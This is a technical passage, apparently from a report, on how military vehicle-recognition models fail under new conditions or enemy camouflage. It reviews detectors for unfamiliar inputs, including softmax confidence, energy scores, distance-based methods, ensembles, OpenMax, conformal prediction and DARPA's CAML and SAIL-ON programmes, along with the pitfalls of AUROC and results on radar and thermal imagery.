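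Each new paint pattern also creates work for Ukraine. Russia needs paint and a few hours of work to repaint each truck, while Ukraine needs thousands of labelled images of the new pattern. Ukraine's large store of battlefield images helps, but it won't include labelled examples of trucks that nobody noticed. Newdick, citing Moore, suggests that programmers could spend huge amounts of time on one pattern and gain very little once the next one appears. Marijan says the tactic suits a war of attrition because it forces the other side to spend resources on adapting.

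The difficulty of disguising a vehicle therefore limits the enemy, but it depends partly on how the recogniser is built. If the recogniser relies on colour, paint may be enough to defeat it. If it relies on overall shape, heat and movement, the enemy has to change several things at once, and some of those changes will slow the vehicle or make it harder to use. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different sensors for this reason. Suppose one disguise defeats a camera 70 percent of the time and another defeats a thermal sensor 70 percent of the time. If the two succeed independently, both sensors fail together 49 percent of the time. They may not be independent, since a thick cover can block both light and heat.

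### Planning for responses the enemy can afford

A builder who can't predict the enemy's choice can list the responses the enemy is able to make and choose the model with the best worst result. If R is that list, and P_r is the distribution of inputs under response r, the rule is:

choose the θ that minimises the largest value, over r in R, of E over Z∼P_r of ℓ(Z;θ)

For A and B, the list contains plain and repainted vehicles. A's worst miss rate is 70 percent and B's is 30 percent, so the rule selects B. If the enemy never repaints anything, B's detection rate will be ten percentage points lower than A's would have been throughout the war. A list full of disguises that no army could practically use would lead the builder to give up accuracy for nothing, while a short list may leave out the response the enemy chooses. Deciding what to list therefore requires evidence about the cost, labour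 and lost mobility of each disguise as much as evidence about the model.

The list should not come only from the people who built the recogniser. A separate team, given the model, a realistic budget and a few weeks, can try to hide vehicles from it. A buyer learns more from the team's success rate at a given budget than from the model's score on last year's disguises. The Go results also suggest repeating the exercise with new attacks after every repair, because some repaired programs would have passed a test that used only the old ones.

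## Building a detector for inputs outside the model's competence

No list of enemy responses, vehicles or weather conditions is complete, so the builder adds a detector, which computes a number for each input and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. Most detectors measure how unfamiliar an input looks. This is an imperfect guide to the model's competence, because a recogniser can read an unfamiliar scene correctly and misread a familiar one. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that nobody has yet established the best way to detect shifts in complex real-world data. A builder therefore has to know how each method can fail before relying on it.

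### Why a recogniser's confidence misleads

The cheapest detector is the confidence that the recogniser already produces. Its last layer gives each class k a score ℓ_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the first class gets 7.39/11.11, or 67 percent. If all three scores triple to 6, 3 and 0, the first class gets 95 percent. The ranking is the same, and confidence rises only because the scores are further apart. The formula does not measure whether the network has seen similar inputs before.

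Common networks tend to produce widely separated scores on unfamiliar inputs. Most image recognisers contain units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and calculates the scores in each region with a linear formula. A straight path away from the training data eventually stays inside one region, where the gaps between scores usually grow in proportion to the distance. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, confidence then approaches 100 percent in almost every direction. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph can only be a limited distance from the training data. Even so, there is no general reason to expect confidence to fall on unfamiliar inputs, and it did not fall in the 2021 Air Force test.

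Dividing the scores by a constant, called the temperature, can correct the average confidence. A temperature of 3 would turn the 95 percent back into 66 percent. But engineers choose the temperature using familiar data, so it corrects overconfidence only on data like that.

### Maximum softmax and energy

The standard baseline raises an alarm when the largest p_k is below a threshold. It needs no extra training and works to the extent that familiar inputs receive higher confidence on average. Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) compared it with several more elaborate methods in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*. One of these, ODIN, uses a temperature of 1,000 and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence, on the theory that this raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The version they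 tested did worse than the baseline at detecting new classes.

Another weakness of the original ODIN matters more for a military. Its designers used sample foreign images to choose the size of the pixel shift. Techapanurak and Okatani cite studies in which detectors tuned this way did poorly when the foreign images came from a different source than the samples. A detector tuned on last year's decoys therefore also depends on a forecast of what future decoys will look like.

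Softmax also discards information. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, although the network found much more evidence for every class. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k / T)

At a temperature T of 1, the energy is −12.4 for the higher scores and −2.4 for the lower ones. High energy means weak evidence for every class, so the detector flags an input when E is above a threshold. The method needs only the scores, but ordinary training does not force familiar inputs to have lower energy, even if they usually do. Training penalises a network for wrong probabilities, and adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. An unknown vehicle with strong tank-like features will also have low energy.

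### Distance from the training examples

Before computing the scores, a network condenses an image into a list of features z, which has 1,024 numbers in an example from Dietterich's *AI in Open Worlds* (2024). A detector can measure how far z is from the features of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance to class k is the square root of

d_k² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

where μ_k is the average feature list for the class and the matrix Σ describes how the features vary within classes. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A difference of 10 in the first feature adds a distance of only 1, while the same difference in the second adds 10.

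This formula assumes that each class forms a single cloud of roughly the same shape. A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need that assumption. It measures the distance to the closest training examples, but it has to store the features of the whole training set. For the 648,000 simulated radar images described earlier, 1,024 features each would take up about 2.7 gigabytes, which could be a burden on a small drone. A third option uses the angle between z and each class's typical direction, and requires retraining the network with a different last layer. It did best on new classes in Techapanurak and Okatani's tests, though Techapanurak had helped to develop it.

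Distance-based detection works best when the unfamiliar object is very different from those in the training data. When Techapanurak and Okatani trained networks on 20 dog breeds and showed them five others, the Mahalanobis detector did worse than plain softmax confidence. A new tank variant is more like a new dog breed than like an unrelated object, so this harder case is the more relevant one for a vehicle recogniser.

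The features themselves may be the cause. A network keeps whatever separates its training classes and can discard the rest. If no two classes in training differed only in what was on the roof, the network may discard information about roofs. A truck with a new launcher on its roof will then have nearly the same features z as an ordinary truck, and no distance formula applied to z can recover the difference.

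In the same study, pretraining the network on a large general collection of photographs greatly improved detection. But the researchers deliberately let that collection include some of the supposedly new dog breeds, to imitate practice. A military can't count on a public collection containing a vehicle that its enemy has kept hidden.

### Why a density model can prefer foreign images

A density model learns the probability density p(x) of the training images, without labels. The obvious detector raises an alarm when log p(x) is low, but it can miss images unlike the training data because the model may give them high densities. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on.

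A biased coin shows how this can happen. If it lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10^70 times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Nobody will ever see it, because sequences with around 600 heads are far more numerous. Smooth, simple images are like the all-heads sequence. A density model trained on cluttered woodland could assign a higher probability to an image of empty snow than to any of its training images.

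One fix is to flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density. This catches the thousand heads, but it misses 600 heads followed by 400 tails, which has exactly the expected probability even though it obviously didn't come from random coin flips.

A related method trains a network to compress and rebuild images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. If the compressed version can hold too much information, the network learns to compress any image and rebuilds unfamiliar ones equally well. Dietterich says of this method that "very few people can get this to work".

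### Disagreement among several models

Several networks trained from different random starting values should agree where the training data determine the answer, and may differ elsewhere. Let p_m be the probabilities from model m, p̄ their average over M models, and H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The disagreement is:

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

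Suppose two models each give a vehicle a 50 percent chance of being a T-62 and a 50 percent chance of being a T-72. Their disagreement is zero, and the likely explanation is a familiar but ambiguous view. If one model instead gives 95 percent to the T-62 and the other gives 95 percent to the T-72, the average is still 50–50, but the disagreement is 0.71 bits. The training data did not determine the answer, so more examples might settle it.

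Five networks take about five times as much computing as one. Monte Carlo dropout approximates them with less computing by running a single network several times, with a random selection of its units switched off each time. Techapanurak and Okatani used ten runs and found it barely better than plain confidence at spotting new dog breeds and foods.

Disagreement between models won't flag an unfamiliar input when the models share a mistake. If every T-72 in the training set stood on the same field, five networks can all learn to recognise the field, and they will then label any vehicle parked there a T-72 with high confidence. Training them on data from different sensors or simulators would make shared mistakes less likely than changing only their random starting weights.

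### Leaving room for an unknown class

A builder could instead add a class called "other" and fill it with assorted images. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al., 2019) explains that neither this nor rejecting uncertain inputs is enough, because the model can be confident about an unknown input. An "other" class also covers only the kinds of things someone thought to include.

Open-set recognition tries to limit the whole region in which a model assigns a known label. Let f(x) be 1 where the recogniser gives x a known label and 0 where it refuses. If O is the space far from all training examples and S is a larger space containing both O and the examples, the open-space risk is:

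R = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

An ordinary softmax recogniser labels everything, so R is close to 1 when O makes up most of S. A rule that refuses any input beyond a fixed distance from the training examples brings R down to zero. OpenMax, a method that Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult published in 2016, does something similar more gradually:

1. Average the scores of the correctly classified training examples in each class.
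2. Fit a curve to the distances of the most extreme examples from that average.
3. For a new input, use the curve to estimate the chance that it is too far from the class to belong, and remove that share of the class's score.
4. Add up what has been removed, make it the score of an "unknown" class, and apply softmax again.

Scores of 6, 3 and 0 give 95 percent confidence in the first class. If the curve gives a 90 percent chance that the input is too far from that class, a simplified version of the method that adjusts only this class lowers its score to 0.6 and gives the remaining 5.4 to "unknown". The result is 91 percent confidence in "unknown".

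The mathematical limits on risk apply to the space in which the method measures distance. If the network gives a new launcher the same features as an old truck, the launcher will not be far from the training data in that space. Boult and colleagues judged the techniques of the time insufficient for deep networks, even though some had proven limits on risk.

Combining the methods can help because they fail on different inputs. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) first puts the detectors on a common scale by converting each score to a p-value, the share of familiar reference inputs that the detector scores as at least as strange as the new input. If two independent detectors give p-values of 2 and 3 percent, Fisher's method combines them into about 0.5 percent. The evidence is weaker when two detectors use the same features, because they partly repeat each other, and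 the paper includes a correction for this. In its main experiments, combining 14 scores made detection more consistent across different kinds of shift.

### Alarms about one input and alarms about a stream

An alarm that checks each image separately can stop a wrong identification. It is badly suited to slow changes, such as Techapanurak and Okatani's example of an ageing outdoor camera, because each image looks only slightly worse than normal. Software can detect these changes by comparing many recent inputs with a reference set.

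Dadalto and colleagues do this by running a detector on every input in both sets and comparing the scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test described earlier, which measures the largest gap, D, between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and a dirty lens lowers them all by a fifth of a standard deviation. A single-input alarm that goes off for 1 percent of normal images would now go off for 1.7 percent, which an operator would hardly notice. The shift should produce a gap of about 0.08 between the two sets. With 100 images in each set, D has to exceed 0.19 to be significant, so the change goes undetected. With 1,000 in each, the threshold is 0.061 and the test will usually detect it. Larger sets help because random differences between images average out, while the shift they share remains.

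A running total can react without waiting for a full batch:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + u_t − k)

Here u_t measures how far input t's strangeness is above average, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for normal variation. With k = 0.1 and an alarm at S = 20, the same shift would set off an alarm after about 160 independent images on average. False alarms would occur about once every 3,200 normal images.

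Tests on streams can also miss new inputs and raise false alarms. One new missile launcher among 1,000 familiar vehicles can change D by at most 0.001, so a stream test cannot replace the alarm about single inputs. A thousand consecutive video frames, just over half a minute of film, may contain only a few independent scenes, so the test can report a change when the camera has only moved to a different stretch of road. The reference set must also stay fixed, because software that always compares this week with last week can miss a change that takes a year.

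The test can also flag harmless changes, such as autumn leaves when the recogniser relies on heat. Dadalto and colleagues therefore run their tests on quantities taken from the recogniser, such as its confidence and features, rather than on raw pixels. This should make the tests less sensitive to harmless changes, but they will also miss important changes that don't affect those quantities.

### Conformal prediction

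The methods so far produce a warning number with no guarantee attached. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, produces a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a stated frequency. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Keep n labelled examples, called the calibration set, out of training.
2. For each one, compute s = 1 − p(correct label), which is large when the recogniser gave the correct label a low probability.
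3. Choose the acceptable miss rate α, and let q be the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the s values are sorted from smallest to largest.
4. For a new input, output every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration examples and α at 10 percent, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.8, the output set includes every label with a probability of at least 20 percent. For softmax probabilities of 66, 24 and 9 percent, the set contains the first two labels, but after the scores triple, it contains only the first.

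The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. If the new example comes from the same source as the 99 others, its s value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any recogniser, but a poor one produces larger sets, which are a useful warning.

The guarantee depends on the new example being interchangeable with the calibration examples. If the sensor changes, or an enemy starts choosing what the camera sees, the new value may nearly always rank above the 90th, and the set will then nearly always omit the true label. The sets may not grow when this happens, because a recogniser that gives a wrong label 95 percent probability will output that label alone. If the vehicle belongs to a class that the recogniser doesn't have, no set can contain the true label.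 When only the inputs have changed, the importance weights described earlier can restore the guarantee, provided that the weights are accurate and the calibration set covers the new conditions.

Even without any shift, the 90 percent is an average across all vehicles. If launchers make up a tenth of them and their sets are right only 60 percent of the time, the overall figure still reaches 90 percent as long as the other sets are right 93.3 percent of the time. A builder who cares most about launchers should calibrate each class separately.

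The same ranking argument also gives a limit on false alarms. If an alarm sounds only when a new input looks stranger than all 99 familiar ones, familiar inputs will set it off at most 1 percent of the time. This limit doesn't determine how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm catches.

Some military models output a number, such as the distance to a vehicle, which needs an interval instead of a set. Moore (2023), in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, proposes training two extra networks on a model's errors, one on cases where the true value was above the prediction and one on cases where it was below. Software then widens the interval until the desired share of recorded cases falls inside. If the interval should cover 90 percent of 200 cases, ten would lie above it and ten below. Moore wants units to collect these cases in the field and recalibrate often, and says that most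 battlefield vision systems have no measure of uncertainty. Moore reports no experiment and takes the method from research on river flow. The intervals would become outdated as conditions change, for the same reason conformal sets do.

### What DARPA wanted machines to report

In 2019, DARPA started two research programmes on the problem. One was Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), which sought systems that could report the conditions they had experience with, the strategies they used, what influenced their behaviour and how likely they were to succeed. According to DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, four companies received contracts worth $20.9 million in total.

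DARPA's announcement *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 percent accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. The second car is the better choice if both records are fair samples of such nights. One error in 100 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5 percent, while 100 errors in 1,000 make a rate below 8 percent unlikely. A hundred attempts during a single drizzle would be much weaker evidence, so a useful report has to describe the conditions as well as the number of attempts.

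*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) lists the four qualities by which DARPA judged these reports. BAE Systems, one of the contractors, published figures for three of them in Planer and Sierchio's *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022):

| Quality | Question | BAE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the system identify everything that affects its competence? | Over 95% |
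| Correctness | Does it know the effect of each influence? | 90% when predicting one strategy, 100% when predicting the mix of strategies |
| Fidelity | Does it predict its performance accurately? | 80% from a short summary of conditions, 99% from the full description |
| Reliability | Does it maintain the stated performance? | Defined, but no figure |

BAE's test used a network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated car. The team generated 80,000 images with conditions such as rain, snow and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second model grouped the images by conditions that affected performance, and grouped similar patterns of activity inside the network into "strategies". If the network used a strategy associated with sunshine when it was dark, the mismatch was a warning. The operator could also set a requirement, such as detecting 99 percent of obstacles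 in time when it is sunny, and the system would suggest an alternative if its predicted performance fell short.

The scores are high, but Planer and Sierchio report no test on a real camera or on a kind of condition missing from the simulator. Their results show that a system can learn which conditions it handles badly among those it has already encountered. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* identifies the general difficulty that a system's self-assessment relies largely on data from its own version of the task. If that version is wrong, the assessment can be wrong too.

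DARPA's other programme, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), dealt with conditions that a system had not met before. Its 2019 solicitation of the same name defined novelty as a situation that violates the system's assumptions about the world, and called for systems that could identify the change, characterise it and respond. DARPA considered open-set recognition too narrow because it handled new classes but not changes of environment, task or goal.

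The programme separated the people who invented surprises from those who built the systems. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how this worked in Monopoly. A system played a series of games, starting under normal rules. The evaluators then changed something, such as the number of dice, at a point unknown to the system's builders, and kept the change for the remaining games. The system could not stop to retrain, and had to give a yes-or-no signal once it was confident that something had changed.

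Evaluators scored the signal in two ways, which *NovPhy* (2023) defines for a version of the game Angry Birds. The first is the percentage of trials detected correctly, meaning that the system raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. The second is the detection delay, which is the average number of changed tasks up to the alarm, counted only over correctly detected trials. A buyer needs both figures, because a system that detects only two changes in ten, each on the first changed task, gets the best possible delay despite missing the other eight.

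*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation of one Monopoly system. The system detected about 90 percent of the easier changes to attributes such as prices or colours, but only 32 percent of the harder changes to how the game represented its board. Its success at detecting novelty was a poor guide to whether it remained competent. With the hardest new kinds of object, it detected 48 percent of changes, twice the best rival's rate, yet its share of wins fell from 76 to 29 percent, while the best rival won 43 percent. It missed two thirds of the hardest representation changes but still won 82 percent of those games.

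A Navy laboratory worked on applying the idea to military simulation. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a software agent that sent a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store guarded by missile launchers. When the researchers increased the missiles' range, the agent did not recognise the change and kept sending aircraft to their destruction. The researchers give 1 for a destroyed target, 0.5 for calling off the mission and 0 for failure, so an agent gets some credit for recognising a hopeless situation. DARPA has completed both programmes. Holder (2025), introducing a journal's special issue on open-world AI, credits SAIL-ON with significant advances.

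### Checks that use outside knowledge

Counting lost aircraft would have exposed the Navy agent's problem without any analysis of its inputs. Many other facts that a recogniser never learned can contradict its answer:

| Outside knowledge | Contradiction | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A "truck" covers a kilometre in ten seconds, or 360 km/h | The tracking software joined two vehicles into one track |
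| Size | A "T-72" is 47 pixels long in a radar image with 30-centimetre pixels, or about 14 metres | Two tanks are parked end to end |
| Map | A "tank" is in the middle of a lake | The lake is frozen |
| Second sensor | A "moving truck" gives off no heat | Smoke or a cover blocks the thermal sensor |
| Friendly position reports | An "enemy" tank is exactly where an allied crew reports being | The report is late or false |

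These checks don't need examples of inputs outside the model's competence, and a person can read and test each rule. Position reports can even show that the meaning of an input has changed, such as when a tank type now belongs to an ally.

A trained detector that reads the recogniser's features misses whatever the recogniser ignores, and so does a second detector that uses the same features. The main advantage of a heat check is that it relies on other evidence, so it is less likely to miss the same vehicles.

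But rules catch only the contradictions that someone anticipated. A new launcher that drives along a road at 50 km/h, with a warm engine and the length of a truck, passes every check in the table. A trained detector may flag its odd outline without a rule about outlines. Because the two kinds of check catch different failures, a builder has good reason to use both.

Some outside limits are also forecasts. Chadwick and colleagues discuss an agent that is given a maximum missile range of 50 kilometres and meets a missile that flies 51. They regard so small an excess as a nuisance that probably makes no difference. An excess of ten kilometres could lead to the loss of an aircraft. No truck will reach 360 km/h whatever the enemy does, but the 50-kilometre limit comes from intelligence about a particular missile. Builders can mark each limit as measured or predicted, as they did for the training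 data. When an input breaks a predicted limit, the limit may be wrong, so the software should raise an alarm and keep the track. If it deleted the track as impossible, it would hide a missile that flies farther than predicted.

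## What detectors achieve and what they cannot do

Every detector needs a threshold, which determines two rates. The true alarm rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Making the detector more sensitive raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic).

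The area has a simple meaning. Draw one familiar and one unfamiliar input at random, and let s be the detector's strangeness score. Then, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s_unfamiliar > s_familiar) + ½ P(s_unfamiliar = s_familiar)

A perfect detector scores 100 percent, and random guessing scores 50. Detectors sometimes score below 50, which means they usually rate the unfamiliar input as the more familiar of the two.

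### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Suppose detector X gives 80 percent of unfamiliar vehicles a higher score than any familiar one, but can't distinguish the other 20 percent from familiar vehicles at all. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Detector Y gives every unfamiliar vehicle a higher score than 90 percent of the familiar ones, but the other 10 percent of familiar vehicles, perhaps those half hidden by trees, score higher than any unfamiliar one. Its AUROC is also 0.9.

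| False alarm rate | Unfamiliar vehicles X catches | Unfamiliar vehicles Y catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0% |
| 5% | 81% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 100% |

A unit whose drones film 10,000 familiar vehicles a day would get 100 false alarms a day with the detector set to a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and 1,000 at 10 percent. If its analysts can check only a few hundred images a day, the unit could use the 1 percent setting but not the 10 percent setting.

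The choice of test images can also inflate a detector's AUROC. If nine tenths of the unfamiliar images are easy ones, on which the detector scores 99 percent, and the rest are new tanks that it can't tell from old ones, its combined AUROC is 94 percent.

A better report gives one rate with the other held fixed, usually as a "false positive rate at 95 percent recall", but papers use this phrase for two different measures. Many papers count familiar inputs as the "positives", so the phrase means the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar ones, which is the miss rate at a 5 percent false alarm rate. In papers that count unfamiliar inputs as the positives, it means the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs. A buyer has to check which measure a supplier means.

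Detectors often look much worse by this measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 recognisers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar photographs, detectors based on the recognisers' confidence or raw scores missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. The team also tested a language model that judged with 96 percent accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. On one unfamiliar data set, the same kind of detector missed more than 95 percent of the examples, about as many as it would have missed by flagging 5 percent of inputs at random.

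### Unknown vehicles in radar images

In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023), of AFRL, tested the same radar recogniser on hard and easy unfamiliar images. Inkawhich first trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90 percent of which showed ships. In each run, seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types were treated as known and the other three as unknown. A small classifier learned the known types from 1 to 25 labelled images each, and the detector used the classifier's softmax confidence.

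Inkawhich trained the classifier in two ways, with ordinary training alone and with outlier exposure added. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to divide its confidence equally among all classes when given unrelated images, here the images from the first stage. The table gives average AUROCs for 25 labelled images per type.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
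| Three held-out MSTAR vehicle types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated radar images of other vehicles (three sets) | 52.5% to 68.3% | 87.2% to 97.3% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |

Outlier exposure raised the score for digits by almost 74 points but the score for unknown vehicles by only 2.3. A supplier who tested only on digits could therefore advertise a large improvement that would hardly help a unit facing a new vehicle. With one labelled image per type instead of 25, the AUROC for unknown vehicles fell to 56 percent, little better than chance, while the figure for digits was still 94 percent.

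The low scores in the middle column show that even very foreign images can be hard to detect. Without outlier exposure, the classifier was usually more confident about a handwritten digit than about a vehicle from a class it was trained on. Inkawhich left the cause to later work. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) offers a possible explanation. When a network is trained on only one kind of image, such as X-rays or satellite pictures, training doesn't reward it for keeping the features that identify that kind, because they don't help it tell the classes apart. The paper proves that an idealised network, which keeps only the information its labels require, loses these features completely. The proof doesn't strictly cover the AFRL network, which learned its features without labels, but the classifier on top of it wasn't rewarded for keeping them either.

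Inkawhich also found, more worryingly for a military, that known vehicles seen at a depression angle of 30 degrees, instead of the 17 degrees used in training, got confidence scores much like those of unknown vehicles. A threshold that caught most unknown vehicles would therefore also flag most known ones at the new angle. Many of those alarms would be unnecessary, since in a separate test with four vehicle types, this kind of classifier still named 81 percent of vehicles correctly at 30 degrees.

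Results also depend on which vehicles are unknown. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five MSTAR types, including the 2S1 howitzer and the BMP-2, and treated the other five, including both tanks, as unknown. Softmax confidence separated the two groups fairly well. When they swapped the groups, keeping the same network design and radar, the boundary between them became much less distinct. Lee and Kim also used the unknown vehicles' scores to choose each threshold, which nobody can do before a war. They warn that a threshold tuned on a few unknown types gets less accurate as more new types appear.

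In Shaya's experiments with incomplete image libraries, described earlier, the network that mislabelled most of the vehicles with partial coverage still recognised 69 percent of the fully covered types at the same angle. A user who checked only the fully covered types would have thought the network reasonably competent. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels and did not test a detector, so a good detector might have caught some of them.

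### Unknown vehicles in visible and thermal images

The Army Research Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University ran a similar test on ordinary and thermal images (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022, *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*). The images came from DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, and showed six types of military vehicle, such as the T-72 and BMP-2, plus a pickup and a sport vehicle. The team made three random splits, each with five types treated as known and three as unknown. Their detector adds a yes-or-no classifier for each known type to check the recogniser's answer.

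| Distance to vehicle | Visible: softmax | Visible: new detector | Thermal: softmax | Thermal: new detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 96.1% | 98.6% | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| 2,000 m | 89.4% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| 3,000 m | 89.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 87.5% |

These AUROCs fall with distance, probably because a vehicle three kilometres away covers few pixels. They also vary a lot between splits. The 87.5 percent at 3,000 metres has a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so its 1.4-point advantage over plain softmax could easily be due to chance.

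The team also measured six-way accuracy, where the possible answers are the five known types and "unknown". On thermal images from all distances combined, the new detector reached 86.4 percent and softmax reached 78.1 percent, although their AUROCs were less than a point apart. This may be because their ROC curves had different shapes, or because the chosen thresholds suited one method better. On visible images at 3,000 metres, the older OpenMax method was slightly more accurate.

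The test is easier than field use in some ways. The team cropped each vehicle using the correct bounding box, so the test included no badly framed targets. The random splits also sometimes make a pickup the unknown vehicle, and a pickup should be easier to tell from tanks than another tank would be.

None of these AUROCs shows directly how many unknown vehicles an operator would catch. A rough conversion is possible if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width. If Φ is the cumulative bell curve, A the AUROC and f the false alarm rate, then:

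true alarm rate = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(A) + Φ⁻¹(f))

| Test | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible images, 1,000 m | 98.6% | 93% | 78% |
| Digits shown to the radar recogniser | 95.8% | 79% | 55% |
| Thermal images, 3,000 m | 87.5% | 49% | 24% |
| Unknown vehicles in radar images | 84.0% | 41% | 18% |

The last two columns are estimates, and real score distributions may be lopsided. But they suggest that a detector with an AUROC in the eighties can still miss half or more of all new vehicles.

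### Have large pretrained models helped?

Large vision models learn general features from millions or billions of unlabelled images, and a builder can then adapt them to a task using only a few labels. They might make better detectors because they learn to distinguish far more things than a recogniser trained on ten vehicles.

Foundation models that have not been trained on radar images are poor even at recognising the objects in them. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025) gave each test image the label of the training image with the most similar features and averaged accuracy over ten tasks. Models trained on photographs or satellite pictures scored 26 to 34 percent, and the best of them had almost seven billion parameters. An 86-million-parameter version of DINOv2 that AFRL had trained further on about 110,000 radar images scored 62 percent. Adding unlabelled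 images from ATRNet-STAR, the Chinese collection that supplied seven of the ten tasks, raised this to 80 percent.

Part of that last gain comes from having already seen the test conditions. On ATRNet-STAR's change-of-scene test, accuracy rose from 21 to 45 percent. But Shaya points out that this test and the collection's standard split divide the same images differently, so the added training images probably included many of the test images, without their labels. The 45 percent is therefore relevant to a military that has collected unlabelled images of the likely battlefield, but the 21 percent is a better guide to accuracy in a place nobody has photographed.

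Inkawhich's 2025 tests measured accuracy and included no unknown vehicles, but one result matters for detection. When the task was to learn from simulated images and recognise real ones, the unadapted DINOv2 grouped images by whether they were simulated or real rather than by vehicle. A distance-based detector using those features would probably have flagged nearly every real image, including those of known vehicles. Further training on radar images made the features of simulated and real images overlap for many vehicles, which should reduce these false alarms.

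The evidence from ordinary photographs is mixed. In Techapanurak and Okatani's dog-breed experiment, described earlier, pretraining raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 61 to 89 percent, but some of the supposedly new breeds were in the pretraining collection. Li and colleagues found that detection of new classes similar to the known ones improved only slowly as models and datasets grew. Even with the largest DINOv2, a classifier trained on both known and unknown examples separated them with an AUROC more than five points short of perfect.

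Better recognition also does not guarantee better detection. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) based the design of a radar recogniser partly on an earlier study that found the two improve together. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested this on 56 versions of one image network with 21 detectors. As accuracy increased, average detection performance first improved and then got worse, and the pattern differed between detectors. A builder who upgrades a recogniser therefore has to test its detector again.

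In military imagery, large pretrained models have clearly improved recognition once engineers adapt them to radar, but there is much less evidence about detecting unfamiliar inputs. Inkawhich's 2023 test used a pretrained radar network and reached only 84 percent on unknown vehicles. Zhou and colleagues note that such radar models have no common benchmark and that nobody has systematically evaluated their resistance to deliberate attack.

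### When detection is possible at all

Near misses could be hard because today's methods are poor or because the training data don't contain the answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a 2022 conference paper that addressed this mathematically. In their setting, an algorithm A receives a sample S of n labelled familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. It must then name familiar inputs correctly and flag unfamiliar ones. Let D be a combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, R_D(h) the average loss of a classifier h on that combination, and H the set of classifiers available. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

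E[R_D(A(S)) − min over h in H of R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every permitted D, with ε(n) shrinking to zero as n grows. The algorithm has to come close to the best available classifier whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

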